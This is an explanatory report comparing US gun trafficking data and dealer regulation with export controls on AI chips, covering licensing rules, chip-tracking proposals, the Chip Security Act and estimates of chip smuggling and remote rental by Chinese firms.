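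These studies all measure where crime guns come from, but reducing the number of new crime guns may not reduce shootings. In a 2000 study, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook tested whether the Brady Act, the federal law that introduced background checks in 1994, reduced deaths. They compared 32 states where the law changed dealers' practices with 18 states and the District of Columbia, which already had similar rules. They found no detectable difference in homicide rates, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. One explanation is that many murderers get their guns from the private market, which the law didn't cover.

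From 1991, California required background checks on nearly all private sales and barred people with certain convictions for violent misdemeanours from having guns. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2018) found no net change in gun homicide over the following decade. Private sellers may have skipped the checks, since unrecorded sales are hard to detect when the state doesn't know who owns each gun.

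### The channels in ATF's trafficking cases

ATF surveyed its agents about 9,708 trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021 and had since closed. The table combines the number of cases in each channel, from ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, with the number of guns, from its *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked*. I calculated the shares of guns from ATF's totals.

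| Channel | Share of cases | Share of guns | Average guns per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | 40.7% | 54% | 20 |
| Straw purchases | 39.5% | 30% | 11 |
| Theft from dealers | 17.3% | 16% | 14 |
| Theft from private owners | 7.9% | 7% | 14 |
| Unlicensed making | 3.0% | 7% | 35 |
| Trafficking by licensed dealers | 1.6% | 6% | 57 |

The widely reported 54% for unlicensed dealing is therefore a share of guns (68,388 of 126,575), not cases. The Week's *Unlicensed dealers and black market guns* described it as a share of trafficked guns "recovered", but 77% of the total was agents' estimate of guns that police had not recovered. The article's 40% for straw purchases is a share of cases. Their share of guns was 30%.

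A few large cases also strongly affect the gun totals. ATF left out one case involving 103,111 silencers and silencer parts, which count as firearms under federal law. Judging by the number of cases in each category, ATF appears to have classed it as unlicensed dealing, so including it would have raised that channel's share from 54% to about 75%. Even without it, 54 cases accounted for a quarter of the guns, and the typical case involved four. The channels also overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

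Unlicensed dealing was still the largest channel by either measure, but the case count is the more stable guide to how often agents encountered it. Neither measure shows how criminals in general get guns, because both include only cases that agents discovered and chose to investigate.

Unlicensed dealers buy guns mainly to resell them, and some get their stock from licensed shops. Agents found both unlicensed dealing and straw purchasing in 778 cases. A background check stops only some of these buyers. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* reports that, among traffickers for whom agents had background information, 37% had no known criminal activity and 27% had a previous felony conviction.

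Licensed dealers appear in under 2% of trafficking investigations, but those cases involve many guns. Their share was almost 9% in ATF's 2000 study, and ATF suggests that better screening of applicants, stronger regulation and better business practices may explain the fall. The figures understate how often licensed shops supply trafficked guns, because a dealer who carelessly sells to a straw buyer may not count as a trafficker.

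Theft probably supplies more guns to criminals than ATF's trafficking cases indicate. ATF investigates thefts from dealers, who must report missing guns within 48 hours, but it generally leaves thefts from private owners to local police. According to ATF, private owners reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, but its trafficking cases included only 9,319 guns from such thefts. Many of the others may have reached criminals without being part of a federal investigation.

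### Home-made guns

A buyer can avoid the dealer by making a gun. For years, companies sold kits containing nearly all the parts, including an unfinished frame that the customer completed with a drill and a few hand tools. Sellers treated the kits as parts rather than guns, so they didn't add serial numbers or run background checks. Buyers could substitute these kits for regulated guns, much as illicit drug makers substitute designer precursors for controlled chemicals.

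Police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. Some of this increase happened because ATF trained police to recognise and report them. Everytown calculates that home-made guns were only 4% of the crime guns recovered and traced between 2017 and 2023.

In August 2022 a new ATF rule made clear that some gun kits count as firearms, which gave their sellers the same duties as other dealers. The number of privately made guns submitted for tracing barely rose, from 27,232 in 2022 to 27,490 in 2023. This may mean the rule worked, but guns are recovered some time after they are sold, and police reporting was changing over the same period.

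Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discussed a kit that a first-time user turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes. The Court decided only that the rule was valid for at least some kits and unfinished frames, and left open whether ATF could apply it to products that need much more work to finish.

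The ruling helps ATF control companies that sell kits, but a 3D printer and a downloaded design can replace much of what those companies supply. In November 2021, investigators searched the home of a convicted felon in Wisconsin and found several printers, design files and a working plastic pistol that an airport metal detector did not detect. No gun dealer had a chance to refuse him, though he was later sentenced to 46 months in prison.

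### The guns already in circulation

The United States has more than 400 million guns, according to Vital City. ATF estimates from background checks that licensed dealers sold at least 15.2 million guns in 2023, about 4% of that stock. Even if dealers stopped selling to traffickers, criminals could still buy, borrow or steal guns that people already own.

New sales still matter more than the 4% suggests. Dealers sold about 49 million guns between 2021 and 2023, or roughly 12% of the stock, yet about half of the guns that ATF traces to a buyer are recovered within three years of their last recorded sale. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of new guns, because dealers also sell used ones and old guns are harder to trace. But many criminals evidently get guns soon after dealers sell them, and stricter dealers could interrupt that supply quite quickly.

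How much this would reduce violence depends on whether the same people would settle for an older gun. A well-maintained pistol from 1990 still works, so existing guns may remain a good substitute for decades.

### Inspections and the policy change of 2025

With certain exceptions, the law limits ATF to one compliance inspection of each dealer a year. Inspectors count every gun in the shop, compare the stock with the record book and review the sale forms. They completed 9,026 inspections in 2023, when there were 92,147 licensees other than collectors. At that rate, ATF would inspect each business about once a decade. Vital City puts the rate higher, at about 15% of dealers a year.

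Dealers who broke the rules used to run little risk of losing their licences. Only 202 inspections led to revocation between 2016 and 2020, or about 40 a year. In June 2021 the Biden administration introduced a stricter policy for five kinds of wilful violation, including skipping a background check and refusing to answer a trace request. ATF would begin revocation for even one of these, except in extraordinary circumstances. Revocations rose to 329 between 2021 and 2023, or about 110 a year. The new policy probably caused the increase, because revocations tripled in the 2022 fiscal year while the number of inspections stayed about the same (The Trace, 2024).

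The Trump administration repealed the policy in April 2025. Everytown calls this an abandonment of the government's responsibility to tackle trafficking, and points out that gun violence fell dramatically while the stricter policy was in force. That timing is weak evidence for the policy, because violence had risen sharply in 2020 and could have fallen back for other reasons. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, considers the administration's changes good for its members. Its training slides still list 14 kinds of wilful violation for which a dealer can lose their licence, so ATF has not given up revocation altogether.

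Inspections have continued at a slightly lower rate. ATF made 9,696 in fiscal 2024 and revoked 195 licences. It made 8,472 in fiscal 2025, according to Smoking Gun, a website that campaigns against gun industry practices. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 722 investigators for this work, or about 12 inspections each. Inspectors found no violations in about 54% of inspections in both years, according to ATF's figures for 2024 and NSSF's for 2025. Dealers' record-keeping therefore seems to have changed little in the first year, though inspectors can more easily spot a missing form than a straw purchase with its paperwork in order.

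## AI chips and the licensing of their export

US law requires a licence before AI chips can go to certain countries or buyers, but the company that designs a chip may never deal with the company that uses it. A gun dealer, by contrast, at least meets the person who takes the gun from the shop. Nvidia sells its AI chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to the US Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were getting hold of the chips, and that he blamed this "very complicated" supply chain.

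### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light. For the most advanced chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from ASML's machines. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear quickly. High-bandwidth memory sits beside each processor in stacks of chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This memory is also in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

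| Stage | Main firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Advanced fabrication for outside customers | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them |
| Design of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) | Nvidia | Over 90% (2024) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others | Spread over many firms |
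| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Over 70% (end of 2025) |

The figures for lithography, fabrication and design come from Sastry and colleagues, and the figure for ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Nvidia's share is smaller if you count the chips that other companies design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or around 5 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak processing rate). Almost 4 million of these are Google's own TPUs. The world total is therefore about 20 million and TPUs are about a fifth of it, so Nvidia can't have supplied much more than 80%.

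Lithography is the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, but ASML sells its machines to chip factories rather than to AI developers. A government can restrict those sales to stop a country from equipping advanced factories, but it can't use them to distinguish a weather service from a weapons laboratory, and the same machines also print chips for phones. Firms further down the chain know more about the final user, though there are many more of them to supervise, as the DEA found with pseudoephedrine distributors.

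### The four properties in 2026

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues scored chips "high" on four properties: compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a few suppliers. These properties became the standard justification for controlling chips, but two years later some hold up better than others.

Large data centres are easy to detect. By one estimate, only about 140 sites in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. It is harder to tell what they are being used for. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying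 to hide the training. Small groups have also trained modest models across several continents over ordinary internet connections. If leading developers could train their models this way, they might not need large data centres that are easy to detect.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop everyone else from using it. But the seller gives up this power on delivery, and the government never had it. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and doubts that smuggling closes much of the gap. The controls probably explain part of that low share, though American companies' huge spending would have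 reduced it anyway.

Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish specifications. Deciding which specification to regulate is harder. Processing rate, memory speed and the speed of connections between chips all affect how useful a chip is, and a manufacturer can reduce whichever one the law limits.

Supplier concentration is the property most likely to weaken. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's exports after the United States tightened its rules, so the control helped Huawei win customers. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's chip industry, while lenient ones let buyers evade them indefinitely. Experts disagree about China's progress. Some put its factories generations behind in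 lithography, while others see its newest chips approaching recent Western designs.

### Chips and uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium and training an AI model to enriching it. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

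The comparison is loose, because uranium ends up in the bomb but a chip doesn't end up in the model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Data then takes the place of uranium, which makes nuclear-style accounting hard to apply. Inspectors can compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it, but a developer can copy data or a finished model without creating a shortfall.

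The paper lists other differences:

- A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium.
- Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a port, and inspectors can't use radiation to check what they are looking at.
- A published bomb design is little use without fissile material, but published model weights let people skip the training run altogether.
- Nuclear controls developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and governments still argue about them.

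The most important difference concerns model weights, because controls on chips could work perfectly and still fail to contain a model that its developer publishes or a thief steals.

Chips also have no obvious counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A regulator can still set a threshold number of chips, but will find it harder to defend than the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235.

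### How an export licence works

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 100 servers, each containing eight Nvidia H200s, from a computer maker in Taiwan. US export law covers the servers even if they never enter the United States, because the chips depend on American technology.

A seller first has to classify the goods. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The main test is a performance score, which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the usual limit of 4,800. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations a second, so its score is the same.

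The seller then looks at the destination and the buyer. Under the rules of October 2023, an ordinary Malaysian buyer generally needs no licence for these chips, but a company headquartered in China does, even for delivery in Malaysia. The seller must therefore find out who owns the customer. It must also check the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for some goods that others can buy without one.

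Sellers must not ignore warning signs, such as a new company with no data centre ordering hundreds of servers, and must keep records for five years. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and describes the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments and may approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse it. For some combinations of chip and country, it starts from a presumption of denial, which an applicant can rarely overcome.

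Unlike the reporting thresholds for chemicals, which depend on quantity, the performance limit applies to each chip, so an exporter needs a licence to ship even one H100 to China.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it to China without a licence.

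In October 2023 the United States dropped the condition on connection speed. It also added a test of performance relative to the chip's area, so that manufacturers couldn't avoid the limit by making smaller chips for customers to combine. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a low score but also the fast memory that is useful for running trained models.

| Chip | Score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
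|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |
| H100 and H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Under these rules, a buyer in a third country could still order chips and pass them on. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies were largely exempt, most other countries got a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and China remained barred. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody knows whether worldwide quotas would have reduced diversion, or how many ordinary buyers they would have delayed.

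The next change relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, ABC News reports, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply requirements. Chips qualified if they scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips scored too high to qualify.

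The licence requirement was the same, and an H200 still scored more than three times the limit, but the policy for granting licences had changed. A chip that BIS would almost certainly have refused to license in 2023 could now go to China. In practice, few may be going. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covers a further rule, from November 2026, on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

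### Keeping track of chips after the sale

A licence covers one transaction, but the chip will work for years afterwards. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and rated how close each is to use. Some of them are:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Export controls, data centre inspections, cloud billing records, analysis of customs data |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
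| Needs research | Counters that meter a chip's work, off-switches, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them |

A registry would be fairly easy to start because fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. But a registry only records what owners report. A smuggler can move a chip without updating its entry, so the authorities also need a way to check where the chip is.

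A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly can't be in China, whose nearest coast is almost 2,000 km away.

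A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network also causes delay. A chip that doesn't answer may be in Shenzhen, broken, or switched off. Someone who managed to extract the secret key could also leave a small device at the approved address to answer for the missing chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET judges the cost of a location-checking system feasible but "non-trivial". It recommends combining the messages with physical inspections and making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the mechanisms have significant shortcomings. Used this way, a location check gives investigators a starting point, as a gun trace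 does.

Metering how much work a chip does is more ambitious. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner with firmware access could interfere with them. One proposal would build about 10,000 tiny security blocks into each chip. Each block would allow a certain amount of work, then stop part of the chip until the block received a new authorisation. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks the blocks would probably need more transistors once designers add protection against physical attacks.

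Designers also cannot add such blocks to chips that customers already own. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then other countries may be able to make competitive chips without the controls.

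No chip will withstand every attack by a government that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari argues that the protection only has to make breaking it more expensive for a company than complying, and leave evidence for inspectors if a government breaks it. IAEA seals work on a similar principle. The harder problem may be political, since few countries would buy chips that the US government could switch off.

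### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest of these ideas to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

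The bill leaves the method open. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, timed messages to a trusted server, and certificates from American companies that they still control their chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a chip that sends a message every day is much harder to divert than one that an auditor counts once a year. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

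The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. But Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that delay-based checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s, so it is hard to argue that the basic method is impossible.

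Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters point to a clause, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, that rules out any reading of the bill that would require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but software that reports a chip's location could still have ordinary security flaws.

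In July 2026 the bill was one of three chip measures due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed to go into the defence package, Faisal reports, but Congress had yet to vote on it. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its tracking software.

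### The burden on harmless users

Critics of chip controls object that most AI has nothing to do with weapons. AI Frontiers argues that a regime built for plutonium is the wrong model for AI, a general-purpose technology that banks, hospitals and shops use. On this view, an "IAEA for AI" would also distract governments from improving the agencies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and consumer products.

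Sastry and colleagues reply that governments should supervise only large concentrations of AI chips. The number of sites would be manageable. If all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world were in clusters of 20,000, there would be 1,000 clusters, fewer than the 1,300 or so facilities and other locations where the IAEA applies safeguards. In reality, many chips are in smaller groups that would be exempt. A hospital with a few dozen chips, for example, would not have to report them.

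The reply works better for supervising data centres than for existing US export rules, which apply to a Chinese hospital buying a single server as well as to a military laboratory. The diffusion rule did exempt small buyers, up to about 1,700 H100s a year, but it was never enforced. Supervising large sites also affects harmless users, because a big cloud data centre rents chips to thousands of customers who may not want officials to know what they are computing.

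A size limit also becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that some dangerous capabilities will eventually need so little computing power that a government following their advice could no longer control them. They expect controls to affect when people get a capability and who gets it first, and they want society to use the delay to build defences. AI Frontiers likewise describes export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. The main disagreement is over whether that time is worth the burden on everyone else who needs the chips.

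## How restricted buyers obtain controlled AI chips

A Chinese company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips can buy smuggled ones, rent chips in another country, or use Chinese chips. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power each route supplies, but smugglers hide their sales and most cloud companies won't say who their customers are.

### The usual smuggling route

The largest American prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged several people, including a co-founder, with sending servers to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises the allegations. A front company ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers as though it would use them itself. It could not store or run so many, and brokers moved most of them on to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth arrived there in April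 and May 2025.

The defendants allegedly told the front company what to order. If so, Supermicro's checks on its customer were little use, because Supermicro's own people were directing the orders.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reporting that a Bangkok firm, OBON, received at least about $2.5 billion of servers in this case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre power, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who compared the order with the country's data centre power would have had good reason to question it.

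Smugglers also hide the route by sending goods through several countries and front companies with doctored export papers and false labels, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. The known cases range from a college student with six older A100 chips to the firm Hao Global, whose case ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Prosecutors have also accused the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in the region, of organising chip smuggling, and he has pleaded not guilty.

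Once the chips are in China, selling them is not a crime there, so dealers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling the chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips would make up about 35% of its total. The share would be 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

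Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One was to count chips leaving lawful trade. Epoch listed every alleged diversion it could find from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

The last adjustment matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China. The total then depends on what share of all smuggling those cases represent:

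| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | About 190,000 |

Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of chip smuggling is detected. Nobody has measured the actual rate, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than drug smuggling, since catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This supports a higher estimate but not a specific number.

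The other method multiplies the number of dealers inside China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Those ranges give a total of anywhere from under 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

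The combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the dealer estimate even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion cases. Both methods allow a small chance of a very large total, so averaging the simulated results raises the median.

Other researchers have published similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

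The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI adapted its dealer model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to individual cases. Its median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro charges became public.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price implied by the Supermicro figures, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate. Some of the gap may not reflect chip smuggling, because countries often record the same trade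 differently and not every server contains AI chips.

Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These counts include only chips that the documents name, so they show that smuggling continues but give little indication of its size.

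### Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

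Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. In a December 2025 statement, the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company.

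Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes during inspections, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a seller that it needs a licence for a particular customer. But government investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before it stopped selling, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

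Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported a further $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed had reportedly also been buying from the server maker Aivres, so another supplier may have filled the orders that Nvidia refused. Some of the hardware may also have been ordered before June.

In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is probably true, but Nvidia could help settle this case by publishing its count. The count would need to match serial numbers with the original sales, because borrowed servers could otherwise stand in for missing ones, just as borrowed plutonium could deceive a nuclear inspector. Even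 then, it would show only where the chips were on the day of the count.

The result would also affect the national estimate. Epoch AI counts the 50,000 chips missing from the first audit as 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be newer and faster than the H100. That is about 40% of all the diversion it found. Its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. If Nvidia has found them all, the alleged total falls to about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

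### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them, through remote access. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia can buy the servers and rent them to a developer in Beijing, who controls them over the internet. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the resulting models home.

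Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed this if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, for instance, rented chips to Alibaba. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that renting supplies more computing power than any other source:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
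| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The rental figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known data centre projects and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

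ChinaTalk also worked backwards from how much computing China's chatbots, businesses and AI laboratories seem to need, and again got 2.8 million. The match may be luck, because the result depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

The delay in communicating with a distant data centre seems less likely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggests. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data with one another inside the building, and the developer can send the training data once over the network or fly it there on storage drives.

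For the US government, renting is still better than smuggling in some respects. The chips stay where inspectors can find them, and the owner can cut a customer off, although the customer can keep any model it has already trained.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure the export rules also use for single chips.

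An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out like this:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s*

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. A newer B200 does roughly 2.5 times as much work, so about 300 of them would reach the limit. The imaginary Malaysian cloud company in the previous section ordered 800 H200s, which would score about 12.7 million. If the company rented all of them to Chinese customers, it would be just over the limit.

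Developers could try to avoid the limit by splitting the work between data centres. The rule adds together "linked" sites, which share resources and work as one system, so a developer who connected several sites for a single training run would probably still exceed the limit. Unconnected sites could each stay below it, but China's developers would need more than 1,350 of them to supply all the rented computing power that ChinaTalk estimates.

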